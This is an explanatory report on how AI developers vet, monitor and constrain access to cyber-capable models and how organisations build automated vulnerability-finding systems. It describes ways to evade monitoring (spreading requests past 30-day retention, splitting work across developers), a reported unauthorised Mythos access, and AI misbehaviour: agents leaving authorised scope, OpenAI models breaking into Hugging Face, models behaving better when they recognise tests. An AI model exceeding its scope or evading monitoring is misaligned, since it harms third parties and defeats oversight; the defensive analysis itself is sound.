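Some applicants fail verification because of mistakes, and developers differ in how easily they let applicants correct them. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By late November, it let some applicants try again, but its support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI had meanwhile found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, apologised, and invited them to reapply without promising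 to restore their access.

### Competence and standing

A passport doesn't show whether someone is a penetration tester, so Anthropic asks for further evidence for Red Team Access. The evidence it asks for depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | What to submit |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Evidence of the organisation's security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill (offensive security certifications, public work such as research or talks, or a redacted internal test report) |
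| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | A business registration at least one year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
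| Government red team | The same team details, confirmation and proof of skill as an in-house red team, without the evidence of a security programme |

CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws. A CVE credit names whoever found a flaw, and a Numbering Authority is an organisation that can assign catalogue numbers. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents.

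A company can show that it has a security programme by submitting the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. The last two come from outside auditors who have examined how the company manages security. A paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year also counts. Critical infrastructure operators can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, and they must also supply their listing in a sector registry.

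An audit report helps a reviewer judge whether a company will safeguard its access, but not whether its testers are skilled. A certification such as OSCP, which requires candidates to break into practice machines, shows skill, but a criminal can pass the exam too. Accreditation is harder to fake because another organisation has examined the firm and a reviewer can look up the result.

Redacted reports are probably the easiest item to fake. A language model can write a convincing report of a test that never happened, and redaction removes the client's name, which a reviewer would need to confirm that the test took place. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

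The list for testing firms is easier to satisfy than it looks, because one recent CVE credit is enough. Matching the list doesn't guarantee approval, however. Frontier models have made flaws easier to find, so a credit is weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago. A patient attacker could earn one legitimately by reporting a minor flaw, though this would get the flaw fixed.

Because Red Team Access is closed to individuals, a researcher with dozens of CVE credits in their own name can get only Defense Access, while a firm with one credit can be eligible for Red Team Access. The researcher could register a company and report the next flaw in its name. But a new company without a credit, membership or accreditation has to wait until it is a year old, and a person working alone can't supply two certified testers. The cost of certification is also a bigger obstacle for self-taught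 testers in poorer countries.

Before October, individuals could get more access. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, independent researcher van de Meer (2026) describes applying in September from a private account. Van de Meer showed photo ID, then filled in a form about the intended work and cited a personal blog and public profiles as evidence. At the time, the programme covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, applied on an earlier form at noon and was approved at 3:27 that afternoon. In the application, it described its work and cited its own article on the Shai-Hulud malware, along with analyses by three security companies.

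Anthropic no longer lists evidence of competence among the requirements for Defense Access. This suits people with little formal standing, such as open-source maintainers, but it leaves an ID check and a written description of the applicant's work as the tier's main protections at entry.

### Declared use

Anthropic asks applicants what their team does and how they will use Claude. OpenAI may ask which defensive tasks they want to carry out. Applicants' answers can affect what they are allowed to do. In September, Anthropic told a customer at the company Fintable by email that it had adjusted the account's safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described" (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

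An applicant's stated purpose is poor evidence of intent, because anyone can write a plausible one and a language model can do it in seconds. It becomes more useful after approval, when a developer can compare it with the account's activity. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives an example from AI tools that design proteins. If a vaccine researcher generated sequences that resemble parts of the flu virus, a reviewer who saw the declared purpose would let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who had claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation.

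That comparison works only if the declaration is specific. A declaration of "authorised security testing" would cover almost anything a hacker might ask for. For Specialized Access, Anthropic makes applicants list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access, which gives a reviewer a narrower claim to assess.

A false declaration also gives the developer grounds for legal action against the applicant. OpenAI lists "legal attestations" among its access controls in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The threat of legal action should deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it will do little to stop a criminal in a country that doesn't prosecute attacks on foreigners.

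Some honest users have no security purpose to declare. Van de Meer ran into Anthropic's safeguards several times while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. An ordinary programmer in the same position might not think to apply to a cybersecurity programme, or know what to write on the form. Researchers whose contracts require secrecy know what they want to do but can't describe it in detail.

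OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a test of usefulness more than honesty. It favours a security vendor with thousands of customers over a team that protects one hospital, even if both are equally trustworthy. It also requires OpenAI to judge whose work matters, which is hard to reconcile with the company's promise in April to use "clear, objective criteria". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power in the industry, since competitive advantage now depends partly on access to models.

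### Authority over the systems tested

Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can submit a redacted contract that shows what a client hired it to do. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and makes users responsible for staying within that permission.

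These are mostly promises about future tests. Neither company's application instructions include a step for submitting permission for a particular job before the model will help with it. A developer that did ask for the document would still have trouble telling whether it authorized the test. The client might have signed for a server that belongs to its hosting company, or the contract might cover last month's test but not this one. An attacker could also forge the document or set up a second company to pose as the client.

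Requiring a signed letter for every test would also exclude legitimate work. Bug bounty hunters rarely have individual contracts, since a company's published rules serve as their permission. Van de Meer sometimes finds strangers' security cameras exposed to the internet and contacts the owners, who can't have agreed beforehand. Anthropic's basic approval also covers coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately so that someone can fix it. OpenAI requires explicit permission even to analyse a system the user doesn't own, so its rule, read literally, excludes the camera work.

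Many companies hire outsiders to test their systems. In that case Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply, so Anthropic vets the people who will write the prompts. The client grants permission for the test, but Anthropic hasn't vetted the client.

### Security controls

Applicants to Anthropic also formally state that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, they need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and must replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the second proof must resist phishing, and programs can no longer use long-lived API keys.

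Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Applicants for Specialized Access also need single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login across services, and centrally managed devices with malware protection. At both of these tiers, an organisation can give access only to members of the team named in its application.

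Anthropic can confirm some of this from its side, such as whether a workspace still has API keys turned on. It can't see who owns a tester's laptop or whether anyone ran a background check, which would find only people with a record anyway. For those controls, the attestation shows only that somebody was willing to make it, since a dishonest firm can lie and a busy administrator can tick the box without asking.

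The requirements are hardest for small organisations to meet. A four-person firm may be excellent at testing but have its staff work on their own laptops. Some countries also restrict employers' access to criminal records, so firms there may be unable to run checks that are routine for US firms.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that the checks catch 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones. All these numbers are invented.

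| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Approved | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 5 attackers get access, but about five in six applicants the developer rejects are honest. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so even a low error rate means rejecting many of them.

Letting people try again helps honest applicants most. Anthropic accepts new applications seven days after a rejection. If all 590 rejected applicants reapplied once and the checks made errors at the same rates, about 470 of the 495 honest ones would get in, along with about 5 more attackers, which would double the number of attackers with access. Real errors are less random. Someone whose country issues no acceptable ID will fail again, while a forger can make a better forgery. OpenAI's policy of not explaining failed checks makes it harder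 for forgers to improve, but honest applicants must also guess what to correct.

Suppose that within a year, thieves take over 0.1% of the 9,410 accounts approved on the first try. That is about 9 accounts, almost twice as many as the attackers got by applying. Nearly all of them belong to honest defenders, so the identity, certificates and declared purpose on file are genuine. A perfect entry check would keep out the 5 malicious applicants but would not prevent the 9 thefts. Halving the thefts would reduce the number of attackers with access by nearly as much, without rejecting any more honest applicants. The number of logins at risk could also be much larger than the number of approvals, because a single Red Team approval can cover up to 75 people.

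OpenAI requires physical security keys on individual Daybreak accounts. A security key signs in by answering a cryptographic challenge, and its answer is valid only for the real website, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration and accepts only keys whose secret can't leave the device. The account settings also turn off password sign-in, codes by text message or email, and ordinary email recovery, since a thief could use any of them to get around the key.

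Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that the rule would take effect on 1 September, but OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October. A member who no longer has a qualifying key can lose access to Daybreak and must then repeat the identity check and reapply. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get back into the account.

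Security keys stop phishing, but they don't stop malware on a computer where the tester has already signed in, so managed devices matter too, and OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Because API keys leak easily, Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives short-lived credentials. None of these measures stops an approved tester from misusing the account, so developers also have to monitor what approved users do.

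### Country, customers and the US government

An organisation can pass every check so far and still be turned down because of where it operates or whom it serves. The reasons for refusing access that Anthropic published in October include the organisation's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that the capability ends up with someone else, and the risk of compelled access. A government might, for example, order a company to let officials use its account.

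Anthropic also said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more likely to pass the capability on or put it to other uses. The December version of the page no longer lists these reasons, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it still applies them.

This caution never amounted to a ban. Anthropic has a separate evidence list for government red teams, and it wrote in a statement on its dealings with the US Department of War that US national security agencies already used Claude for work including cyber operations. GovCon Wire reported that, according to a US official, the National Security Agency got Mythos through Project Glasswing. A private contractor that tests police networks might therefore face more suspicion than a government team doing the same work.

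Ownership can matter as well as location. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the IAPS paper that proposed differential access, recommends looking at where an organisation operates, who owns it and who supplies it.

Country and ownership checks address the risk that a state could force an honest employee to hand over the company's login, which an identity check can't address. But country and ownership are crude measures of that risk. An attacker can set up a front company in an accepted country and hide its real owner, while a hospital's security team in an excluded country can't qualify, whatever documents it submits. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and applicants in regions without it can use ChatGPT only with its standard safeguards.

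The US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access and can presumably check names against intelligence that private companies don't see. Anthropic doesn't explain in its help pages what officials examine or whether they can reject an applicant. A European grid operator that wanted to run attacks against its own network would have to show that it has authority over the grid and explain which attacks it can't carry out with Red Team Access. It might reasonably hesitate to put that in writing when a foreign government is involved in the review.

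The US government had already influenced who could use Mythos. MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) reported that in June, while access was suspended following a government directive, officials cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In October Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

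### Other ways to check

Anthropic already uses proof of control in a limited way. It tells organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain if they have one. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider must also run a command or complete a setup step in their cloud account, which shows that they administer it. This would be harder to fake than a company name on a form.

A developer could extend the method to the systems that a tester wants to attack. The tester would publish a code on the target website or add it to the software project's repository, and the developer would look for it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites confirm control of a domain similarly. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's application instructions describe such a check for test targets. For maintainers and in-house teams, passing the check would be stronger evidence than a promise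 that somebody approves each test. However, an intruder who had already broken into the site could also pass, and the check would exclude bug bounty hunters who have permission to test a site but can't publish on it.

The evidence lists for infrastructure operators and testing firms also include registry entries, which a reviewer can check in minutes. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes adding membership of industry groups that share information about threats. A registry entry proves that an organisation exists and has a recognised role, but not that the person applying represents it. Small operators, and those in countries without such a registry, may have no entry to submit.

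The most detailed proposal for vouching comes from biology. Feldman and colleagues want researchers to apply for AI tools through their university or employer, which would confirm their identity, role and planned use. The company hosting the tool would keep a list of trusted institutions. An independent researcher could look for an institution to sponsor them, and the sponsor's standing would suffer if the researcher misused the tool. Hosts would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists, and they would share the names of users they had expelled so that a banned user couldn't move to a competitor.

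Part of the argument relies on a protein design being of little use without a laboratory, and on most laboratories belonging to institutions. Cybersecurity is different because an exploit requires only a computer, and many bug hunters and open-source maintainers work alone. A professional association or open-source foundation could sponsor them, but it would risk its own members' access for people it barely knows. Shared exclusion lists also spread mistakes. OpenAI's faulty verification process caused people to lose their approved access at one company. With a shared list, a similar error could exclude them from every company that uses it.

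*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body could accredit individuals as qualified cyber experts. This would help when an applicant competes with the developer, which then has a commercial reason to refuse access. The paper also suggests rechecking applicants regularly or ending their access when a particular job is done. A recheck might reveal that a company has changed owners since it was approved, and ending access would leave fewer dormant accounts to steal.

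Governments have left most of these decisions to developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that cloud companies should vet customers who rent enough computing power to train frontier models, and notes that the US Commerce Department has proposed checks on foreign cloud users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that no binding rules in its field require anyone to verify who uses a model, and that cloud providers check their customers inconsistently. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how models handle dangerous biology questions, notes that other fields verify people through the users' institutions, but nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity.

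Digital credentials could reduce how much applicants have to reveal. Anthropic already accepts one for checking age. A user with the Yoti identity app can share only the fact that they are over 18, without revealing a name or document. In principle, a certification body could issue a similar credential confirming that someone holds a current penetration-testing qualification, which would let a pseudonymous researcher prove their skill. Anthropic doesn't offer this for cyber access, and its identity check rejects digital IDs. A bare yes or no would also make it hard to recognise a banned user who came back with a new account, so the credential would have to include a code that stayed the same each time the person applied to the same developer.

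## Monitoring use after approval

Entry checks cover an applicant's past and promises, but misuse happens after approval. It is hard to identify from the requests alone because, as OpenAI points out, defensive and offensive work often rely on the same methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep monitoring accounts after approving them. Security specialists must accept closer surveillance to join Anthropic's October programme. Classifiers still block some of their approved work, although LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as giving them Claude models without filters in exchange for the surveillance.

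### From a flag to a withdrawal

Anthropic stores the prompts and answers of everyone in the Cyber Verification Program unless their organisation has an exemption. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people review the flags. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. OpenAI also has a milder option, because it trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as high-risk.

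Storing requests matters because one request rarely reveals a plan. Suppose an approved user asks on Monday which versions of a file-transfer program have known flaws, on Wednesday for proof that one of those flaws is real, and on Friday for help sorting a large file of customer records. Each request could be ordinary work, but together they might be steps in a data theft. A system that checks each request separately and doesn't store it can't detect the pattern.

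Anthropic gave this reason in August for its plan to require 30 days of data retention on its most capable models. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected customers to dislike the rule and saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Companies rarely argue for rules they expect to drive customers away, so Anthropic's concern about these attacks is probably sincere. A count of the attacks detected through stored data would be stronger evidence for retention.

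Keeping requests for only thirty days also limits monitoring. If an attacker spreads the three requests over two months, the first will be deleted before the last is sent. An attacker can avoid detection even more easily by splitting the work between two developers, since neither sees the other's half.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other patterns that are visible only across requests, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, several accounts working together, and threats disguised as routine research. Some problems that show up only in a longer record aren't the user's fault, such as an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

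Reviewers have a hard job because an authorised penetration test looks like a break-in from start to finish. The applicant's declared use helps, but reviewers may still have to ask for proof that the client permitted a particular test. Neither company's help pages give the number of reviewers, their qualifications or the time a review takes. An approved team would be wise to keep records of each test's permission, agreed scope and dates easy to find.

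### Account controls

Monitoring may expose a thief after some damage is done. Account controls are meant to keep the thief out, and each control works against a particular kind of theft.

| Control | Attack it addresses | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | A fake login page that collects a password and a one-time code | Malware on a computer where the user has already signed in |
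| Short-lived credentials instead of fixed API keys | Someone finds a key in published code or an old log and uses it | An intruder on the machine that receives the new credentials |
| Network allowlist | Someone uses a stolen credential from another network | An intruder already inside the approved network |
| Managed devices | Malware on a tester's laptop takes over a signed-in session | Malware that the protection software doesn't recognise |
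| Limited seats | Theft of one login among hundreds, some of them rarely used | Theft of one of the remaining logins |

Fixed API keys are a weak point because a key works for anyone who has a copy. If a programmer pastes one into a script that ends up in a public repository, a stranger can use the account without logging in. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access workspaces use keys that expire within seven days. A thief who finds a new key can therefore use it for up to a week, and an automated agent can do a lot in that time.

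Anthropic will close this gap on 15 December 2026, when Defense Access will start requiring phishing-resistant sign-in and its workspaces in Claude Console will stop allowing API keys. Anthropic advises customers to switch now to Workload Identity Federation, which uses short-lived credentials. A nightly code scan that still depends on an API key will likely stop working.

Anthropic's help page for Red Team Access is inconsistent about API keys. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they replace keys every seven days, but also instructs administrators to turn keys off before the workspace can become active. The attestation may refer to keys used elsewhere in the organisation. Either way, a red team has to build its tools to work without keys.

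Seat limits matter because every extra login is another that could be stolen. If each login had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year (a made-up figure), a team with 10 logins would have about a 1% chance of losing at least one, and a team with 75 would have about a 7% chance. Anthropic counts administrators towards the limit, presumably because they can change who has access.

Anthropic recommends treating each approval like any other privileged access. A company with all three tiers would give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work Red Team Access still blocks, and Red Team Access only to its offensive testers. The rest of the security team and developers who do security work would get Defense Access, and everyone else would get none of the three. Someone who stole a developer's login would then get a model that can validate flaws but still has safeguards against building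 offensive tools.

### Confidential data in the logs

A stored security session can be dangerous in itself. It may contain a company's source code, the location of a flaw and a working exploit, and anyone who reads the record can use the exploit until the company installs a patch. A developer that stores such sessions for thousands of defenders has a collection that intelligence services would want. Deleting the sessions after 30 days only partly reduces the risk, because many patches take longer than that to write and install.

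Security firms also hold secrets that belong to their clients, and a contract may forbid sharing them with anyone else, including an AI company. OpenAI acknowledges that for many organisations, mandatory data retention conflicts with security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve.

Under zero data retention, the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers, and its staff can't review their content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. Automated checks still examine requests during processing, but only one at a time. Zero retention protects against someone reading or stealing the text later, but it doesn't hide the request from the developer's computers while they process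 it.

Customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange zero retention separately. Anthropic lets organisations use its programme with zero retention if they already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. That permission covers only internal work, so a security firm can't rely on it for client work, where promises of confidentiality tend to be strictest.

#### Storage that the customer controls

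Both companies have designed an option between full data retention and none. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. At the start of December, customers could only register their interest. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain who can read a flagged conversation stored there, or whether the customer must agree each time. A company with confidential code should ask about both before signing up.

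OpenAI has described its own system, Private Safety Processing, in more detail. The customer's prompts and answers stay on the customer's infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which OpenAI can act on. To appeal, a customer can check its own records and choose what to show OpenAI.

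OpenAI previewed the system in August with a few early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September. By late November, according to OpenAI, projects with zero retention had to set up the system before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI therefore no longer accepts checks that look at one request at a time for its most restricted model.

OpenAI may have to judge an alert without reading the conversation, which is a weakness of this design. The label "Exploit development, high severity" would fit both a crime and a red team's routine work. Customers can share the records to clarify what happened, but a malicious customer can send a selective or invented version. OpenAI's August description doesn't explain what would prevent customers from altering data on their own servers.

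| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard programme terms | With Anthropic | Content that reviewers need to assess a flag |
| Anthropic's zero-retention exemption | Anthropic keeps no copy | No stored content |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (planned) | Cloud infrastructure under the customer's control | Anthropic's help page doesn't specify |
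| OpenAI's zero retention | OpenAI keeps no copy | Limited signals about single requests, without the text |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure | The category and severity of alerts, including alerts about patterns |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The organisation's own machines | Nothing |

#### Cloud providers

Some customers use a model through another company's cloud rather than directly from its developer. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, for example, an approved organisation must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location it uses.

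Amazon Bedrock can't yet support human review, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that have negotiated a retention exemption. A bank without an exemption can't use the programme on Bedrock, even if it would let Anthropic review its prompts. Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available, Anthropic plans to open applications to Bedrock customers that join it.

OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock too, but with older models. Its help page lists GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. A company that has to stay on Bedrock for contractual reasons may therefore be using models a generation behind.

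### Keeping the model within scope

An honest user with a secure account can still cause damage if the model attacks the wrong system. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands without anyone reading them first, and a permitted target often connects to systems that belong to somebody else.

Developers can train a model to stay within limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Customers can also enforce limits outside the model, which works even when the model makes a mistake. OpenAI recommends several ways to do this for agents in Codex.

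- **A sandbox** keeps the agent in a controlled environment, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. OpenAI advises testing its boundaries regularly.
- **A permission profile** turns the written scope into rules that the software enforces. If the client has authorised a test of two servers, for example, the profile can block connections to any others.
- **Auto-review** checks an action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block one that risks serious destruction. Organisations can adapt the review policy to their own work.

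In August OpenAI urged Daybreak customers to switch Codex from full-access mode to auto-review, so some were evidently running security agents without that check.

OpenAI's scope test put easy targets next to a hard task. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left its scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in every run. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs, since one violation in fewer runs would give a higher figure. If OpenAI did a similar number of runs with instructions, finding no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. A firm that runs thousands of tasks a month could therefore still see some violations.

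Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment evaluations in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. The report also covers a simulation of more ordinary work, based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement is clear but much smaller than the nearly eightyfold drop between the two security models in the test with the easy targets.

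A model can leave its scope even when it has written limits, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute showed. The institute told agents to act as security experts in an exercise, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute switched off the classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

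According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went outside the intended limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models, but we can't tell which lab's models are more reliable without knowing the number of runs for each model. The events show the risk of letting an agent reach systems it has no permission to attack. A client could avoid much of that risk by having the testers download their tools beforehand and then cutting the connection.

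### Failures and a reported breach

In the most serious confirmed failure, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July. No approved defender was involved, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't either. Stricter customer vetting would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models itself. The UK AI Security Institute has separately found that testers could get past the safeguards on an OpenAI model.

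The best-known case of outsiders gaining access to a restricted model is less certain. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, which communicated through a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). To guess the address, the group used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

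The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It did not confirm the details of Bloomberg's account.

If the account is accurate, the group bypassed the vetting by using a contractor's access. Phishing-resistant sign-in might not have helped, since a contractor can have a valid login. Restricting the model to named users on approved networks would have been more useful, because guessing the model's address would not have been enough to get in.

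Searching the prompts for attacks would probably have found little, because the group apparently didn't attempt any. Anthropic would have needed to notice who was connecting and from where. The device rules and seat limits in the Cyber Verification Program apply to customers. The program's help page doesn't describe the controls on Anthropic's own vendors.

### Logs on a model the organisation runs itself

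An organisation that hosts an open-weight model can record each prompt and answer, every command the agent runs, the output, and the network traffic. It can keep these records for years, so it could still detect slow misuse that outlasts a developer's 30-day retention period. It can also keep the exact version of the model and rerun a suspicious session later, though the answers may differ slightly between runs.

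Someone has to build the logging, protect it and read the results. Hugging Face's log of a single intrusion contains 17,000 actions, which would take a person about 47 hours to read at ten seconds each. An in-house team that runs agents every day needs its own automated flags, plus someone with the authority to stop an agent at night.

Independent monitoring is harder to arrange, because in a small team the person who administers the model may also administer the logs, and could delete evidence of their own misuse. Sending a copy of the logs to a system with different administrators reduces that risk. But the organisation still sees only its own activity, while a developer can notice when accounts at several companies start making the same strange requests.

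When a team hosts its own open-weight model, account controls mainly protect what the agent has access to, since anyone can download the model itself. That access may include passwords for internal systems, a list of known flaws and a connection to the production network. The team therefore needs managed devices and short-lived credentials as much as an Anthropic customer does, even though no model developer requires them.

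When a team runs its own harness on a rented model, the team and the model's developer may each keep a record of what the agent does. The developer sees only what passes through the model, so if the harness runs a command and doesn't send back the output, that output appears only in the team's log. The developer's record is harder for a dishonest employee on the team to alter. Under zero retention, the developer keeps no record, so the team's log may be the only way to reconstruct what an agent did.

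## How an organisation builds the capability itself

An organisation that builds its own system needs a model and a harness, and most of the engineering goes into the harness. The best-documented harnesses come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, finding and patching flaws in open-source software. The teams then published their code, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares all seven systems. Microsoft has described a similar system, MDASH, which its engineers use on Windows and Azure.

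### The pipeline

These systems differ in detail but go through roughly the same steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | The code and systems the team has permission to test | A ranked list of files or functions, with the points where outside data enters | The ranking leaves out the flawed file |
| Prepare a runnable copy | Source code and build instructions | A working copy with extra memory checks, and small test programs that feed it data | The build fails, or the copy differs from the real system |
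| Search for flaws | The ranked code and the runnable copy | Suspected flaws, each with a location and an explanation | Missed flaws and false alarms |
| Prove them in isolation | A suspected flaw | An input that triggers it | No working input, so a real flaw looks like a false alarm |
| Remove duplicates | All the findings | One entry for each underlying flaw | One flaw fills the list, or two flaws end up as one entry |
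| Write and test a patch | Source code, proof and the software's tests | A code change that stops the proof and passes the tests | The patch blocks that proof but leaves the flaw |
| Pass it to a person | The flaw, proof, patch and test results | A fix in the software, or a rejection | More reports than anyone can read |

MDASH chooses targets by reading the code and its past changes to work out where an attacker's data could enter. If it chooses badly, the search that follows can miss a flaw. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes one such miss, in which the flaw was in a parser but the system had prioritised other files.

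The competition relied on OSS-Fuzz for the runnable copy. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project with ready-made builds for more than 1,000 open-source programs. A team testing its own company's private code has to write the build and the test programs itself. Builds can also take up a lot of disk space. The network analyser Wireshark needed about 1 TB in the final, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably crashed two of the leading systems.

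Most finalists searched for bugs in two ways. One was fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. The other was to have a model read the code and reason about what could go wrong. The model can also write good starting inputs for the fuzzer, and the fuzzer can show the model which code those inputs reach.

Reading code helps most with flaws that span several files. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The service copied a record that contained the address of a block of memory, but didn't copy the block itself. It later released the same block twice, once for each record, which could let an attacker take over the machine with two network packets and no password. The mistake involved six source files, and the best evidence for it was another place in the code where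 programmers had handled the copy correctly.

Models also raise false alarms, so MDASH passes each suspected flaw to a second group of agents, which argue for and against it. In a Microsoft test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private driver that the company uses in job interviews, and raised no false alarms. It also rediscovered 27 of 28 past flaws in an old copy of a Windows component. The driver test was a single run on an exercise, and Microsoft warns that the result on past flaws doesn't predict how many new ones MDASH will find.

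Proving that a flaw is real is the hardest step. CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 known flaws, gives a system the vulnerable code and a short description, and the system must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In June 2026, MDASH failed on 52 of the flaws. It missed the flaw in 8 cases, found it but classified it as a false alarm in 10, and couldn't produce a working proof in 34. Many of the programs accept only files with a complex structure, such as fonts or video, and reject a malformed file before it reaches the flawed code. For one Windows component, Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that builds valid log files, because general models haven't learned the format.

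Without deduplication, the results can be useless. Lacrosse, one of the finalists, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Systems usually compare where the program crashed, and some use a model to judge whether two proofs have the same cause. A patch provides another check, because proofs that stop working after the same small change probably share a cause. MDASH removes duplicates before the proof step, so it doesn't prove the same flaw repeatedly.

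According to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), a patching system in the competition received the full source code, a proof, the test program and scripts that check the software's normal functions. It checked each patch against the proof and the scripts. Because a patch can block one input while others still trigger the flaw, several finalists tested their patches against more proofs before submitting, and two also fuzzed the patched program.

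Most teams' patch accuracy exceeded 75%, but two teams managed only 31.7% and 23.3%, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on a few targets. One of those two finished fourth. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

The people who review and fix reported flaws can easily become the bottleneck. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained about valid reports that came without patches. Microsoft sends MDASH's findings to the tools where its programmers already review code, so each finding has an owner and a process for fixing it.

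### How much depends on the harness

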